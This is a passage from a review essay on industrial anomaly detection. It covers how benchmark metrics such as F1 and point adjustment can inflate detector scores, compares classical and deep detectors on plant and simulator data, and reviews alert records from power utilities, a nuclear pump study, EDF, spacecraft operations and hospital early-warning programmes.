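Hartung and colleagues use a version of the F1 score that compares stretches of time instead of single samples. They also report the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC), which covers all thresholds. The mean F1 of the 30 methods fell from 0.859 on the simulator to 0.532 on the real plant, and the mean AUPRC fell from 0.906 to 0.361. The highest F1 any method reached on any of the three plant datasets was 0.718.

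They give three reasons for the drop. First, simulator faults usually begin as a sudden step and last for the rest of the run, whereas plant faults develop over 10 to 60 minutes and at first look like normal variation. Second, controllers hide faults. If the liquid level in the plant's boiler starts to change, a controller adjusts the heating to hold it steady, so the evidence appears in the heating instead of the level. A detector that monitors levels and temperatures but not the controllers' commands can miss the fault. Third, sensor noise is 5 to 20 times higher in the plant. A 1% deviation is ten times the simulator's noise but about equal to the plant's.

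All three explanations are plausible, but Muraleedharan and colleagues did not test them separately, for instance by adding realistic noise to the simulator, so it is unclear how much each one matters. They also rule out errors in marking the faulty periods, saying they knew when each fault began and ended. That is true of the faults the operators caused, but the team marked the naturally occurring ones by looking at the data, so some of those boundaries are a matter of judgment.

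Simulator results were also a poor guide to choosing a method. *Deep Anomaly Detection on Tennessee Eastman Process Data* (2023) was an earlier benchmark meant to help industry make that choice. But in the newer tests, one forecaster that ranked 28th of 30 on the simulator ranked first on both the water and the butanol data. The method that ranked first on the simulator also ranked first on the fuel-additive data, but 23rd on butanol. *Batch Distillation Data for Developing Machine Learning Anomaly Detection Methods* (2025), from a related project, reports that methods that did excellently on the simulator gave very poor results in preliminary tests on a real batch plant.

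Wagner, Hartung and colleagues (2025) released the Munich recordings in *NoBOOM* as part of a larger collection, which they describe as the first set of real chemical process data for testing anomaly detectors. It includes data from a running process at the chemical company BASF and from laboratory and pilot plants. The BASF data are the closest to industrial operation, but the company has not let the researchers publish every detail of the process, so it is harder for outsiders to work out why a detector missed an anomaly.

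### How benchmarks inflate scores

An F1 of 0.718 sounds moderately good, but its meaning depends on how much of the recording is faulty. A detector that flags every sample has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the faulty share p, so its sample-by-sample F1 is 2p / (1 + p). Faults fill a quarter or more of the test time in all three plant datasets:

| Test data | Share of time faulty | F1 from flagging everything | Mean F1 of the 30 methods | Best F1 |
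|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 25% | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Fuel additive | 36% | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Butanol | 41% | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.62 |

On the butanol data, the average method did no better than this crude benchmark, and the best did only slightly better. The comparison is rough, because the version of F1 in the last two columns would score a single flag that never ends differently.

When faults make up much of a test recording, the F1 score also hides false alerts. Suppose a detector flags 90% of faulty samples and 1% of normal ones. If 41% of the recording is faulty, its F1 is 0.94. If the only fault in 100 days lasts an hour, its F1 is 0.07, because nearly 2,900 false flags far outnumber the true ones.

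The scoring habit called point adjustment can inflate results even more. If a detector flags any sample within a fault, the scorer credits it with the whole fault. Suppose a recording has 10,000 samples, including ten faults of 100 samples each. A detector that flags 1% of samples at random hits about ten faulty samples and 90 normal ones, for an F1 of about 0.02. But each fault has a 63% chance of containing at least one flag, so point adjustment credits the detector with about 634 faulty samples and raises its F1 to 0.74. If the same faulty samples came as two faults of 500 each, the F1 would be 0.95.

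The same effect occurs on real benchmarks. In *An Evaluation of Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis in Multivariate Time Series* (2021), a random detector reached a point-adjusted F1 of 0.96 on WADI, a water-distribution testbed, while flagging only 0.17% of the samples. A high point-adjusted score on long faults is therefore almost no evidence that a detector works.

Researchers have since proposed replacements for point adjustment. Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, tested eleven of them with random scores on six benchmarks. A single random attempt did not easily score well on any of them. But researchers often run a method several times and publish the best result, and some of the replacements failed badly under that practice. Measured by affiliation F1, the best of three random attempts on the largest benchmark came within 10% of the best real detector on a quarter of the recordings.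 With 41 attempts, this rose to 98%. Measures based on precision and recall mostly avoided this problem, because a random detector's precision stays close to the share of the data that is faulty. Lyu recommends these measures and asks researchers to state how many runs they tried.

Some test faults are also too easy to find. Hartung and colleagues cite a study in which an untrained neural network scored above 0.93 on the simulator, higher than any of their own 30 trained methods, although the two studies may have scored results differently. *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed* (2020) points out that many anomalies in data from Yahoo and NASA come near the end of the recording, perhaps because machines often run until they fail, so a program that flags the last sample would do well. The same paper argues that these datasets contain so many labeling errors that a perfect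 score should arouse suspicion.

Operators also care about how early an alert comes and how many alerts one fault produces, but ordinary F1 ignores both. Suppose a fault lasts an hour. One detector raises a single alert at the start that lasts half an hour. Another waits 20 minutes, then switches on and off ten times, for half an hour in total. Both flag the same share of the fault, so they get the same F1, but the first leaves more time to act and interrupts the operator only once. *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* (Wagner, Nair and colleagues, 2025) proposes nine properties that a good measure should have, including a preference for early alerts and for fewer repeated ones. None of the 37 existing measures it examines has all nine. The paper introduces two new measures that do, though the same researchers chose the properties. Its formal analysis assumes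 that the anomaly labels are correct, which is doubtful for some of the plant data.

### Eleven detectors with a fixed false-alarm budget

Blakely avoided some of these problems by fixing the false-positive rate at 0.1% in advance and reporting the share of disturbed samples that each detector flagged. This measure does not depend on how much of the test recording is faulty. The 11 detectors fall into four families:

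- Classical: Hotelling's T-squared, PCA, a change-point detector, and an isolation forest, which scores a reading by how easily random splits separate it from the rest.
- Neural: an autoencoder and a forecaster.
- Dependency: two models that look for broken relationships between variables.
- Causal: three models that try to learn which variables drive which.

Blakely ran the detectors on the Tennessee Eastman simulator and on the sodium loop at Argonne. He altered recordings of normal running to imitate what an intruder in the control system might do. Seven kinds of disturbance worked on both systems, each at four levels of severity. The main results are for the second level, at which readings are often far from normal but never leave their allowed range.

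The table takes the best result in each family for each of the seven shared disturbances and averages them.

| Family | Detectors compared | Disturbed samples flagged, simulator | Disturbed samples flagged, sodium loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | 4 | 86% | 72% |
| Causal | 2 | 83% | 29% |
| Dependency | 2 | 69% | 15% |
| Neural | 2 | 49% | 4% |

One causal detector is missing because it produced too few distinct scores to set a usable threshold at 0.1%. The classical average on the loop hides large differences between disturbances. At least one classical detector flagged every sample of five disturbances, but the family flagged only 6% of a sixth and none of the seventh, which every other family also missed on both systems. No neural detector flagged more than 12% of the samples of any disturbance on the loop. A low rate can still reveal a disturbance, since a detector that flags 10%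 of the samples in an hour-long disturbance raises 12 flags, but several neural results were at or near zero.

Blakely also tried the simplest kind of fixed alarm, one that sounds when a sensor leaves its allowed range. On the sodium loop it gave no false alarms. Across the eight disturbances that affected a sensor with a limit, its median detection rate was zero at the first three severity levels and 11% at the fourth. It did better on a disturbance designed to push readings out of range, flagging 67% of samples at the third level and 83% at the fourth.

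The design of the test largely determined both results. The limits came from the plant's own record, so normal readings from that record had little chance of crossing them, and the milder disturbances stayed inside them by construction. An engineer guarding against a particular hazard might set a limit elsewhere, so the comparison is a weak test of well-designed alarms. It does show that a plant's readings can be greatly disturbed and still stay within their usual ranges, and that simple statistical models can catch many such disturbances with few false alerts.

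The disturbances a detector catches depend on what it measures. The change-point detector scores only how fast readings change, so it missed constant offsets and frozen sensors on the loop. PCA compares levels, so it separated the frozen sensors perfectly. Blakely concludes that a site can probably manage with a few classical detectors if they measure different things. An average detection rate would not show whether the detectors measure different things.

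The ranking of the detectors carried over from one system to the other better than their detection rates did. At the 0.1% budget, about 22% of detector pairs swapped order. With so few detectors, the agreement could be partly luck, and Blakely calls it positive but not statistically significant. More surprisingly, the ranking changed more between two disturbances on the same system than between the two systems for the same disturbance. If that holds elsewhere, knowing the fault matters more than knowing the plant when choosing a detector, and nobody has that information for unforeseen faults.

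These rates may also be too favourable. Blakely set the thresholds on data the detectors had trained on, and the test periods came from inside the training record, so the results do not show whether the 0.1% rate would hold in the following month.

### Why deep methods won one study and lost the other

Hartung and colleagues write that deep methods consistently beat simple ones on the real plant, while Blakely found that the neural detectors performed worst. Part of this conflict comes from how Hartung and colleagues compared the methods. Their average F1 of 0.624 for deep methods uses the best method on each dataset, which is not always the same one, while their 0.562 for simple methods comes from the best single method. The tables in their *Supporting Information for: Beyond Tennessee Eastman* (2026) show that the best single deep method averaged 0.590, which cuts the lead from 0.062 to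 0.028. Only seven of the 26 deep methods had a higher average F1 than the best simple one.

The lead disappears on AUPRC, where the same simple method ties for the highest average, 0.405, and the four simple methods together average 0.384, more than any of the deep families. The team's February 2026 abstract, which accompanies these tables, says that simple techniques such as PCA often match or outperform complex models. The tables support that statement at least as well as they support the one in the June paper.

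The neural detectors' near-total failure on the sodium loop still needs explaining. The two studies differ in several ways:

| | Hartung and colleagues | Blakely |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | F1 and AUPRC | Disturbed samples flagged at a 0.1% false-positive rate |
| Tuning | Settings chosen for each method on each dataset | One configuration for both systems, with no tuning of the neural settings |
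| Faults | Real faults in a running plant, with controllers responding | Changes written into normal recordings, with no response from controllers |
| Operating regime | Steady running only | Almost entirely steady running |
| Detectors | 26 deep, 4 simple | 2 neural, 4 classical |

The operating regime is unlikely to be the cause, since both studies tested steady running. The number of detectors may matter, because in each study the family with more detectors did better, and testing more detectors gives a family more chances of a good result.

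A detector can score well on F1 and still far exceed a 0.1% limit on false flags. When 41% of a recording is faulty, a detector that flags 80% of faulty samples and 20% of normal ones has a sample-by-sample F1 of 0.77, higher than any method's score on butanol. In a control room, it would produce 576 false flags a day.

Tuning probably matters too, since a neural network's performance depends heavily on settings such as its size and training time. Hartung and colleagues spent up to 24 hours of computing per method and dataset to find good settings. Blakely used the same settings everywhere to keep the comparison fair, but this may have hurt the neural detectors more than PCA, which has few settings to tune.

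The type of fault may also affect which method performs best. When someone edits a few channels in a recording, the other readings do not change as they would in a real fault, which may break correlations in a way that PCA detects well. Blakely says only that the missing response could make a disturbance easier or harder to detect.

Other comparisons suggest that deep and simpler methods often perform similarly. On data from simulated jet engines, *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Pay Off for Industrial Monitoring?* reports an F1 of 0.796 for a deep autoencoder and 0.785 for an isolation forest, while a large pretrained model did much worse on other measures. In *Revisiting OmniAnomaly for Anomaly Detection*, Alves, Martins and colleagues (2026) compared a well-known neural detector with PCA 100 times on each of 28 computer servers. PCA did about as well, and better once they removed point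 adjustment. *Position* (2024), a critique of research in this field, also found that PCA outperformed more complex models on its multivariate benchmarks. For a plant that runs steadily, the evidence favours starting with PCA and using a deep method only if it beats PCA at the site's own false-alarm budget.

As a first step towards settling the dispute, Hartung's team could use the scores they already have to report how many faults each method catches at a 0.1% false-positive rate. The water data cover about 520 hours of running, which is long enough for this. The 30 hours of fuel-additive data are too short because they contain only 3,600 samples, and 0.1% of those is fewer than four.

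In a decisive experiment, operators would cause a set of faults on a real plant while its controllers are running. The researchers would also write the same faults into normal recordings to check whether artificial disturbances favour classical methods. They would compare equal numbers of classical and deep detectors, with equal effort spent on tuning each group. They would set thresholds on data from one period and test on data from a later one, and the main result would be the number of faults caught early enough to act on. If deep methods led only after tuning, or only when scored by F1, that would explain the conflicting results.

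### Finding the step that fails

Even a fair ranking does not explain why a detector failed. Shi and colleagues looked for the weak step between residual and alert. They took the saved residuals of five detectors on three industrial testbeds (15 combinations) and changed one later step at a time. Their main measure was the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack sample scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

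The first step was to check the normal reference, which is the average and spread of residuals in the training data. In seven of the 15 combinations, typical residuals in the test recording were far above this reference, which suggested that it no longer fitted. Updating the reference with recent data raised the AUC in four of those seven combinations and lowered it in all eight of the others. The mean AUC was 0.751 with no references updated, 0.759 with all of them updated, and 0.809 with the check's recommendations followed. The check looks at a whole recording after the event, so a plant could not use it in this form on live data.

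Detectors with the same problem sometimes needed different fixes. NSIBF and GDN both flagged about 80% of normal samples on the SWaT water testbed, but still ranked attack samples above normal ones fairly well. For NSIBF, a threshold that followed recent scores was enough, cutting the false-positive rate to 3.3% while still flagging 71% of attack samples. The same change left GDN with a false-positive rate of 10.4%. Updating GDN's reference as well lowered the rate to 1.3%, but the detector then flagged only 35% of attack samples. A third detector, TranAD, ranked attacks no better than chance with every reference tested, so no threshold could have made it work on that recording, although excluding the longest attack improved its results.

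Shi and colleagues found that how well a model predicts normal running is an unreliable measure of how well it detects faults. Engineers may judge models this way because they often have plenty of normal data and few faults. The researchers adjusted GDN so that its error on normal data fell by 27%. Its average precision, a measure similar to AUPRC, fell from 0.573 to 0.452 when they recalculated the reference for the new model, but rose to 0.593 when they kept the old one. A vendor's claim that a new version fits normal data better is therefore weak evidence that it catches more faults.

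The method for finding the weak step does not yet work on every kind of process. In tests on short batch runs from the NoBOOM collection, the check recommended an update for 17 recordings, but the update helped in only five. A check that works on continuous water treatment may need a different design for a process that restarts with each batch.

### Shutdowns, rare disasters and successful warnings

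In *What Streaming Anomaly Detection Finds (and Misses) in Industrial Time Series*, Parrino, Ajenjo and colleagues (2026) applied 29 methods to a much longer recording that extends beyond steady running. It comes from the cooling-water intake of the Blayais nuclear power station in France, where leaves and other river debris can clog the filters and cause an automatic reactor shutdown. The data are hourly readings of filter pressures, wind, water levels and river flow from 1996 to 2021, and include 20 such shutdowns in six groups.

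Most methods found the two obvious groups of events, but few found the isolated ones. Many also flagged the same moments in July 2012 and July 2013, when the operator had shut down one reactor on schedule. The readings had departed from the normal pattern, so these flags were correct by the methods' standard, but they were false alerts for an operator looking for clogged filters. A maintenance calendar would have explained them.

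The distillation and sodium-loop tests could not reveal this problem, because Hartung and colleagues removed startup and shutdown from their data and Blakely's record contained neither. Blakely expects the ranking of the detector families to reverse in a plant that often changes state, because a neural network can learn several patterns of normal running and a single PCA model cannot. This prediction is reasonable, but his data could not test it. Until someone does, a good score from steady running is not evidence that a detector can stay switched on during startup.

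Test recordings also leave out the worst faults. Hartung's team point out that severe equipment failures and chains of faults are unsafe to reproduce, even in a small plant. Testing a detector on kinds of fault withheld from its developers is better than using only familiar ones, but researchers still have to think of those faults and be willing to cause them.

None of these tests involved an operator who had to decide what to do, and this affects the scores. In the French data, many methods flagged 20 March 2007, when high river flow and a strong spring tide made clogging likely. No shutdown followed, so the alerts counted as false. Parrino and colleagues suggest that staff may have acted in time to prevent one. If so, the methods detected a real danger and were penalised for it. Any detector in service would be penalised in the same way if its alerts led people to prevent an accident, because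 the record would contain no event to match them. To score such alerts fairly, a site needs to record what the operator found and did. The Blayais data could not include this for these methods because EDF, which runs the station, has not put any of them into operation.

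## Records of detectors in industrial service

Power companies have run learned detectors on working equipment for well over a decade. Their alerts usually go first to analysts at a central office, who call the plant only if they think something is wrong. This review lets a company tolerate far more false alerts than an operator at a console could, but it suits only faults that take hours or weeks to develop.

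### From a research reactor to monitoring centres

The engineering company Curtiss-Wright developed an early detector of this kind, the System State Analyzer, in the late 1980s. It tried the method with Argonne National Laboratory on the Experimental Breeder Reactor II, but according to Nuclear Engineering International, computers were then too slow to run it across whole fleets of plants. Argonne later developed the Multivariate State Estimation Technique (MSET). *Application of a model-based fault detection system to nuclear plant signals* (1997) demonstrates MSET on operating data from the Crystal River-3 nuclear plant in Florida and describes it as sensitive and fast. The developers and the plant's owner carried out this demonstration, which is not a record of service.

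Methods of this family keep a library of normal states, each a set of readings from one moment. They measure how similar the current readings are to each stored state, then combine the stored states into an estimate of what the readings should be. MSET does this with matrices that also allow for similarities among the stored states. A simpler relative, kernel regression, takes a weighted average:

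estimate = Σwᵢxᵢ / Σwᵢ, with wᵢ = exp(−dᵢ²/2)

Here xᵢ is a stored state and dᵢ is its distance from the current readings. Suppose a pump's library holds three states: 60% load with a bearing temperature of 55°C, 80% with 60°C, and 100% with 65°C. An engineer counts 20 percentage points of load or 5°C as one unit of distance. The pump now runs at 80% load with the bearing at 65°C. The squared distances are 5, 1 and 1, and the weights are 0.08, 0.61 and 0.61. The estimated temperature is therefore 62°C, which leaves a residual of 3°C. A fixed alarm at 80°C would not sound, nor would one at 66°C, and the limit cannot go much lower because 65°C is normal at full load.

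The same calculation estimates the load at 88%, so the load meter also appears to be wrong by 8 points, although it is working correctly. Farber and Al Rashdan (2025) call this smearing, in which a fault in one variable produces errors in others, in *Unsupervised Process Anomaly Detection and Identification Using the Leave-One-Variable-Out Approach*. An analyst who receives a list of the most suspicious sensors therefore can't assume that any of them is faulty.

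The power industry calls learned anomaly detection "advanced pattern recognition". Combined Cycle Journal's *DIAGNOSTICS, PROGNOSTICS* lists it as one of the two main programs at a typical monitoring centre, alongside one that tracks thermal efficiency. POWER reported that the utility Entergy installed a version from SmartSignal that reads plant data in near real time. Nuclear operators moved more slowly. POWER's *Reducing Nuclear Plant Operations and Maintenance Costs Through Online Monitoring* says that a few had started monitoring programmes while others hesitated, and that the alerts went to engineering staff. The Electric Power Research Institute's *I4Gen Project 2* found that the industry made very little use of newer data-driven tools. The longest service records therefore mostly concern older and simpler methods, and provide little evidence of how deep neural networks would perform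 in the same job.

### A year of alerts at Duke Energy

Duke Energy, an American utility, monitors hundreds of key components across its power plants from centres in North Carolina, Indiana and Florida. Greg Augspurger, the centres' technical manager, says in EPRI Journal's *EPRI, Industry Collaborators Explore the Enormous Potential Value of Data* that analysts open a case for about 1% of alerts and that 70% of the cases are actionable. The centres made more than 400 "catches" in 2017.

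If each catch was one actionable case, these figures imply that the analysts opened about 570 cases that year and received about 57,000 alerts, or 157 a day. Only seven alerts in a thousand led to action. Several alerts may have belonged to the same case, so the share that reflected a real problem could be higher. But such low precision is close to what we would expect when faults are rare, and the record shows that a detector like this can still be worth running.

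Duke can handle 157 alerts a day because analysts review them centrally. An operator at a single console who received that many would have no time for anything else. If the analysts called a plant about every case they opened, all of Duke's plants together would get about 11 calls a week, and about eight of them would need action. The drawback is that the analysts discard 99 in 100 alerts, and Augspurger does not say how many of those later turned out to be real.

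One of the catches was a large motor outside a power plant that was running too warm for its load and the outside temperature. The analysts asked the plant to check an air filter that was not due for replacement for months, and staff found it clogged with dust from a dirt road that served a construction site. An engineer writing alarms for the motor would probably not have listed nearby construction as a cause. Checking the filter was also cheap, which made it easy for the plant to agree.

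A more expensive case involved a recently rebuilt steam turbine. The software detected a small step in vibration that the plant's operators had not seen. The analysts were concerned but thought the machine might just be settling in. After another small step a month later, Duke took the turbine out of service, and inspectors found that it was throwing off small pieces of its blades. Augspurger put the cost of replacing the turbine at up to $35 million. The first alert was correct, but the turbine ran for another month. The delay did no great harm because the damage progressed slowly.

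Duke also had a large burst of false alerts, which Augspurger calls a "storm", when the polar vortex brought extreme cold and the equipment moved outside the range in the training data. His team retrained the software to accept the lower temperatures. An average alert rate is a poor basis for staffing a centre because false alerts can arrive together, as they did here when the cold affected many machines at once and also made real faults more likely.

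### Ten months of data from a nuclear feedwater pump

*Unsupervised Causal Deep Learning-Based Anomaly Detection in Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (2023) is one of the few studies in which plant experts reviewed every alert period. Saxena, Goldfarb and Clark, engineers from GE Research and the nuclear operator Constellation, chose a plant where a worker on a routine tour had noticed trouble with a pump that feeds water to the reactor. A thrust bearing was close to failure, and the repair forced an unplanned outage. The team used ten months of hourly readings from 35 channels to find out whether a detector would have given earlier warning.

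They trained a neural network on periods well away from repairs and outages. It used the previous five hours of readings to predict the next two. The detector raised an alert only if the residuals were large in total and also came mainly from a few sensors. This second condition helps an analyst, because it means that every alert points to particular measurements. The model flagged 758 hours, but the experts had only 13 periods to review:

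| What plant records showed | Alert periods | Score in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Pump wobbling or its shaft running off-centre | 6 | True |
| Vibration sensor broken or without power | 3 | True |
| Staff manually adjusting oxygen in the feedwater | 4 | Late |

The study counts all 13 detections as correct, which is generous. In the four oxygen cases, the model missed the gradual change in oxygen level and reacted only when staff corrected it. Operators consider an alert about work a colleague has just done to be false, and the plant's experts asked the team to suppress such alerts. By that standard, nine of the 13 were useful.

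The three sensor faults are more valuable findings than they may seem. One vibration sensor had broken and was reporting zero, so a fixed alarm on it could not have sounded, as with the stuck tank gauge. The detector flagged the fault because the other readings no longer agreed with the sensor. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's summary *Public Meeting on Condition Monitoring* (2026), bad or unreliable instruments also account for most of the alerts from Curtiss-Wright's software.

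The first alert about the failing bearing came 5 days and 10 hours before the worker noticed the problem, but it soon stopped. A lasting alert began 2 days and 18 hours before the worker noticed. A site that waited for four hours of continuous flags, to avoid reacting to noise, would have lost more than two and a half days of warning. Saxena and colleagues suggest that staff could have used the remaining time to reduce the load on the pump or switch to another system. The plant had a planned outage within a month of the failure, and the hope was to keep the pump running until then, but the data can't show whether the bearing would have lasted.

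Several features of the study make the results look better than they would in service. The team picked these ten months because they contained a known failure. The false-alert count covers the whole period, including the data used for training. The experts judged that the chosen sensors could have revealed only one of the six unplanned outages, so the claim that the model missed nothing rests on a single event. A detector that misses nine faults in ten would still pass a one-fault test 10% of the time. The team also replayed stored data, and nobody acted on an alert. Saxena and colleagues call the work a proof of concept and "far from deployment".

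### Monitoring a whole plant without tuning each model

The GE model covered one pump, but Idaho National Laboratory (INL) wants to cover most of a nuclear plant, including the many systems for which nobody would pay an engineer to build a model. Its learned detector, ALARM, cleans the data, sorts sensors into overlapping groups by how strongly they correlate, and fits a model to each group. *Continuous Online Monitoring for Process Anomaly Detection and Predictive Maintenance* (Farber and Agarwal, 2024) reported that ALARM formed more than 1,000 groups from over 1,500 sensors on data from a nuclear plant. Four of the groups detected a problem in a condenser, which turns exhaust steam back into water, without ALARM having been given any information about the problem.

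One of the models in INL's ALARM predicts each sensor's reading from those of all the others in its group. Farber and Al Rashdan found that it usually outperformed PCA and autoencoders on simulated data but did worse than them on a real water loop. The comparison favoured PCA and the autoencoders, because the researchers gave them the best size for their compressed layer, which a plant would not know in advance. The ALARM model has no such setting. A plant with 1,000 groups to maintain may reasonably accept a somewhat weaker model that it does not have to tune.

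Farber and Agarwal give no count of false alerts, which is the number a plant most needs for software on this scale. If each of 1,000 groups made one decision an hour with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, together they would raise 24 false alerts a day. At 15 minutes each, an engineer would spend six hours a day dismissing them. Idaho National Laboratory acknowledged in 2021 that plants may reject a tool if handling its false positives uses up the money it saves. It traced false positives to an overly narrow range of normal operation, an inadequate model, or missing inputs that would have explained the reading. Grouping would also help with real faults, since the condenser problem would otherwise have reached the analyst as four separate alerts.

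Changes in reactor power are another source of false alerts. Nuclear plants run at or near full power most of the time, so there is little data from other power levels. Farber, Al Rashdan and colleagues (2023) warn that detectors may give false alarms when the power drops. *Subspace-Driven Learning for Anomaly Detection in Process Transients*, by Yun, Jiang and colleagues, reports that nuclear monitoring centres are already adopting automated detectors, and that these should work best at stable full power. The detectors are therefore least reliable during power changes, when operators are also making the most changes to equipment.

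A separate model for start-ups can help locate faults. In slides published with those of Iyengar (2026), in *Public Meeting on Digital Condition Monitoring and Maintenance and Diagnostic (M&D) Centers*, the diagnostics company Metroscope described a plant that was losing 6 megawatts after a start-up. A model of steady running showed that steam was leaking through a drain, but not which one. A second model, which compared valve positions with those in earlier start-ups, identified three drain valves that had stayed open. Operators then fixed the problem and recovered the lost power.

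### A daily list of unusual forecasts at EDF

The French electricity company EDF uses a detector called TAMIS to check planning data. Each day EDF forecasts how its power stations and reservoirs will run over the next 24 hours, with 48 half-hourly values per series. TAMIS looks for forecasts that differ from those of the past three years. It does not monitor equipment for dangerous conditions, and a missed anomaly would lead to a poor production plan, not directly to an accident.

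Vautier, Caron and colleagues (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Production*, explain how it works. The software describes each day's forecast with 20 simple features, such as its maximum, its largest jump and its number of missing values. One detector scores how rare each feature's value is. The other scores how far the value extends the historical extremes:

score = 0.5ᴷ⁻¹ − r × 0.5ᴷ

K is the value's rank from the nearer end of the historical range, so a new record has K = 1. For a new record, r is the old range divided by the extended one. Suppose a station's daily maximum has varied between 0 and 100 megawatts. A forecast of 101 gives r = 0.99 and a score of 0.50, while a forecast of 150 gives r = 0.67 and a score of 0.67. Values outside the ten most extreme score zero. EDF wanted this scoring because a rare value may matter little to production planners.

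A third model combines the two scores. EDF's experts trained it on 6,931 days they had labelled by hand, 376 of them anomalous, so TAMIS is not purely open-ended. The software then ranks the results and emails a short report of the highest-ranked cases to a group of experts, who decide what to investigate.

Before TAMIS, the main difficulty was the number of alerts. The experts say that the daily report lets them concentrate on the most serious deviations, but Vautier and colleagues don't say how many alerts it has contained, how many were real or what the experts did about them. They attribute most false positives to events unlike anything in the training data. Duke's experience in the cold and the false alerts that INL expects at reduced power likewise involve unfamiliar but harmless operation.

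The experts' verdicts on the reported cases also serve as labels for retraining, which is a practical way to adapt the software to a new power station. But an anomaly that ranks just below the cut-off gets no review and no label, so retraining can't use it to correct the ranking. EDF could check for such misses by adding a few randomly chosen low-ranked forecasts to each report.

### What spacecraft controllers want from a detector

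Spacecraft controllers also watch thousands of measurements from equipment they can't inspect. Operations engineers helped define what a useful detector should do for *European Space Agency Benchmark for Anomaly Detection in Satellite Telemetry* (2024), and gave the highest priority to identifying anomalies without false alarms. False alarms take effort to resolve and discourage operators from using the system. According to earlier literature cited in the paper, they are the main obstacle to wider use in space operations.

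The engineers also want exactly one alert for each anomaly, because repeated alerts are nearly as annoying and confusing as false ones. They rank detection timing lower for ground-based mission control. A plant operator with 30 minutes before a trip would rank it much higher, so a detector that suits a satellite control centre may be a poor choice for a chemical plant.

Researchers have begun to design for these conditions. *Toward Deployable Satellite Anomaly Detection* (2026) compares methods on recordings from two missions, of 84 and 21 months, and measures computing time as well as accuracy. *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (Alcarria, Sánchez and colleagues, 2026) addresses the lack of labelled faults early in a mission with a detector that needs no labels, starts making predictions in the second month and retrains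 every month. It scores about 0.70 on both missions by F0.5, a version of the F1 score that gives more weight to precision. A detector whose alerts were 80% correct could get that score while missing more than half of the anomalies. Controllers might accept this if their fixed limits still caught the dangerous anomalies, but they would need to know which ones the detector missed.

### Missed faults and the alarms already installed

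Most published service figures count successes. GE, for example, said its monitoring centre served 502 customer sites in 2014 and provided assistance more than 8,000 times, or about 16 times per site. These figures show that customers used the service, but not how well it detected faults. Duke's 400 catches don't show this either without the total number of detectable faults its equipment developed in 2017, since 400 would be most of 450 but only a fifth of 2,000.

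Utilities could go through the repair orders and insurance claims that major equipment failures leave and check whether the detector had raised an alert before each failure. An insurer's experience suggests that the results would be mixed. Erik Verloop of FM Global told EPRI Journal that he recalled cases in which a monitoring centre had noticed something, but poor communication or slow action by the operator led to losses of tens of millions of dollars. Those cases would count as detections in a test of the software, even though the plant lost the equipment. Curtiss-Wright's engineers listed similar problems in their slides for the NRC meeting: communication, too little knowledge of what the plant is doing, lack of follow-up, and not enough time.

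Comparisons with existing alarms are even scarcer. Saxena and colleagues compared the timing of their early warning with a worker's tour, but didn't say when the pump's own alarms would have sounded. Curtiss-Wright gives a clearer example in the slides published with Iyengar's. The oil temperature in a support bearing rose by about 20 degrees Fahrenheit, and the analysts asked the plant to check the oil cooler and its fan. Staff traced the rise to an oil pump that had tripped shortly after it was started. No alarm had sounded, and the control system still showed the pump as running. Staff started the second pump and the temperature fell.

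Here the detector found a fault that the installed alarm had missed, and the plant confirmed it by sending someone to look. The analysts' first guess about the cause was wrong, but it still led staff to the right equipment. Because the vendor chose this case, it can't show how often detectors find faults that alarms miss. To measure that, a plant would have to record every significant fault over several years, including when the detector, the fixed alarms and the staff each noticed it. It would then count the faults that only the detector caught in time, and those that the detector missed but an alarm caught.

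## Hospital studies of alerts and the teams that answer them

Industrial service records seldom show what would have happened without an alert. Hospitals have better evidence on this, because many ward patients deteriorate every year and hospitals record which of them die. Hospitals have also tried sending alerts to nurses at a remote centre, to staff at the bedside, and to emergency teams.

Most of the models in these studies predict a known harm, such as cardiac arrest, an unplanned move to intensive care, or sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), rather than detecting anomalies of any kind. Staff who receive an alert therefore know which danger to look for and have established treatments for it. The models' accuracy figures don't apply to a detector that looks for unforeseen faults in a plant, but plant operators can still learn from the hospitals who should read alerts first,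 how many false ones people can cope with, and how to tell whether answering them did any good.

### Nurses who screen alerts from a distance

Kaiser Permanente, which owns 21 hospitals in northern California, runs a system called the Advance Alert Monitor that is organised much like Duke Energy's monitoring centres. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes the system's model as a logistic regression, which adds up weighted measurements and converts the total into a probability. The researchers fitted it to 649,418 hospital stays, and the patient deteriorated in 19,153 of them. Every hour, the model estimates the chance that a ward patient will die on the ward or need an unplanned move to intensive care within 12 hours, and the system raises an alert when that chance reaches 8%.

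A remote nurse, not the ward staff, sees the alert. The remote nurse reads the patient's records and contacts a rapid-response nurse at the hospital, who examines the patient and calls the physician. The physician can start treatment, move the patient to intensive care or arrange palliative care. The remote nurse then checks that the staff follow the protocol. Rapid-response nurses are on duty around the clock and have no regular patients to leave when an alert comes.

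The model raises about one new alert a day for every 35 patients. Kaiser Permanente later put the total at more than 16,000 alerts a year across its 21 hospitals, or about two per hospital per day. The alert threshold keeps this load light, but it also causes the model to miss about half of the patients who deteriorate, so ward staff still have to notice those patients without an alert.

Kaiser introduced the programme at 19 hospitals one after another between 2016 and 2019. Escobar and colleagues calculated scores retrospectively for patients at hospitals that had not started yet, so they could compare patients who crossed the same threshold with and without the programme. Within 30 days of the alert, 15.8% of patients died with the programme and 20.4% without it. After adjustment for age, severity of illness, trends over time and other factors, the risk of death was 16% lower with the programme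 (95% confidence interval 10% to 22%). If the programme caused the whole difference, it prevented about one death for every 26 patients with an alert.

There are reasons to doubt that the programme saved lives. Kaiser randomised the order of the hospitals only for the first three. The researchers also found no clear change in treatments or in how often staff measured vital signs, so they can't say how the programme might have saved lives, and they acknowledge that a general change in hospital culture may explain the result. But such a change should also have helped patients on the same wards who never triggered an alert, and their adjusted risk of death fell by only 3%, which could be chance. These patients were healthier, though, so they had less to gain. The 3% figure also suggests that the extra attention to alerted patients did not harm the others.

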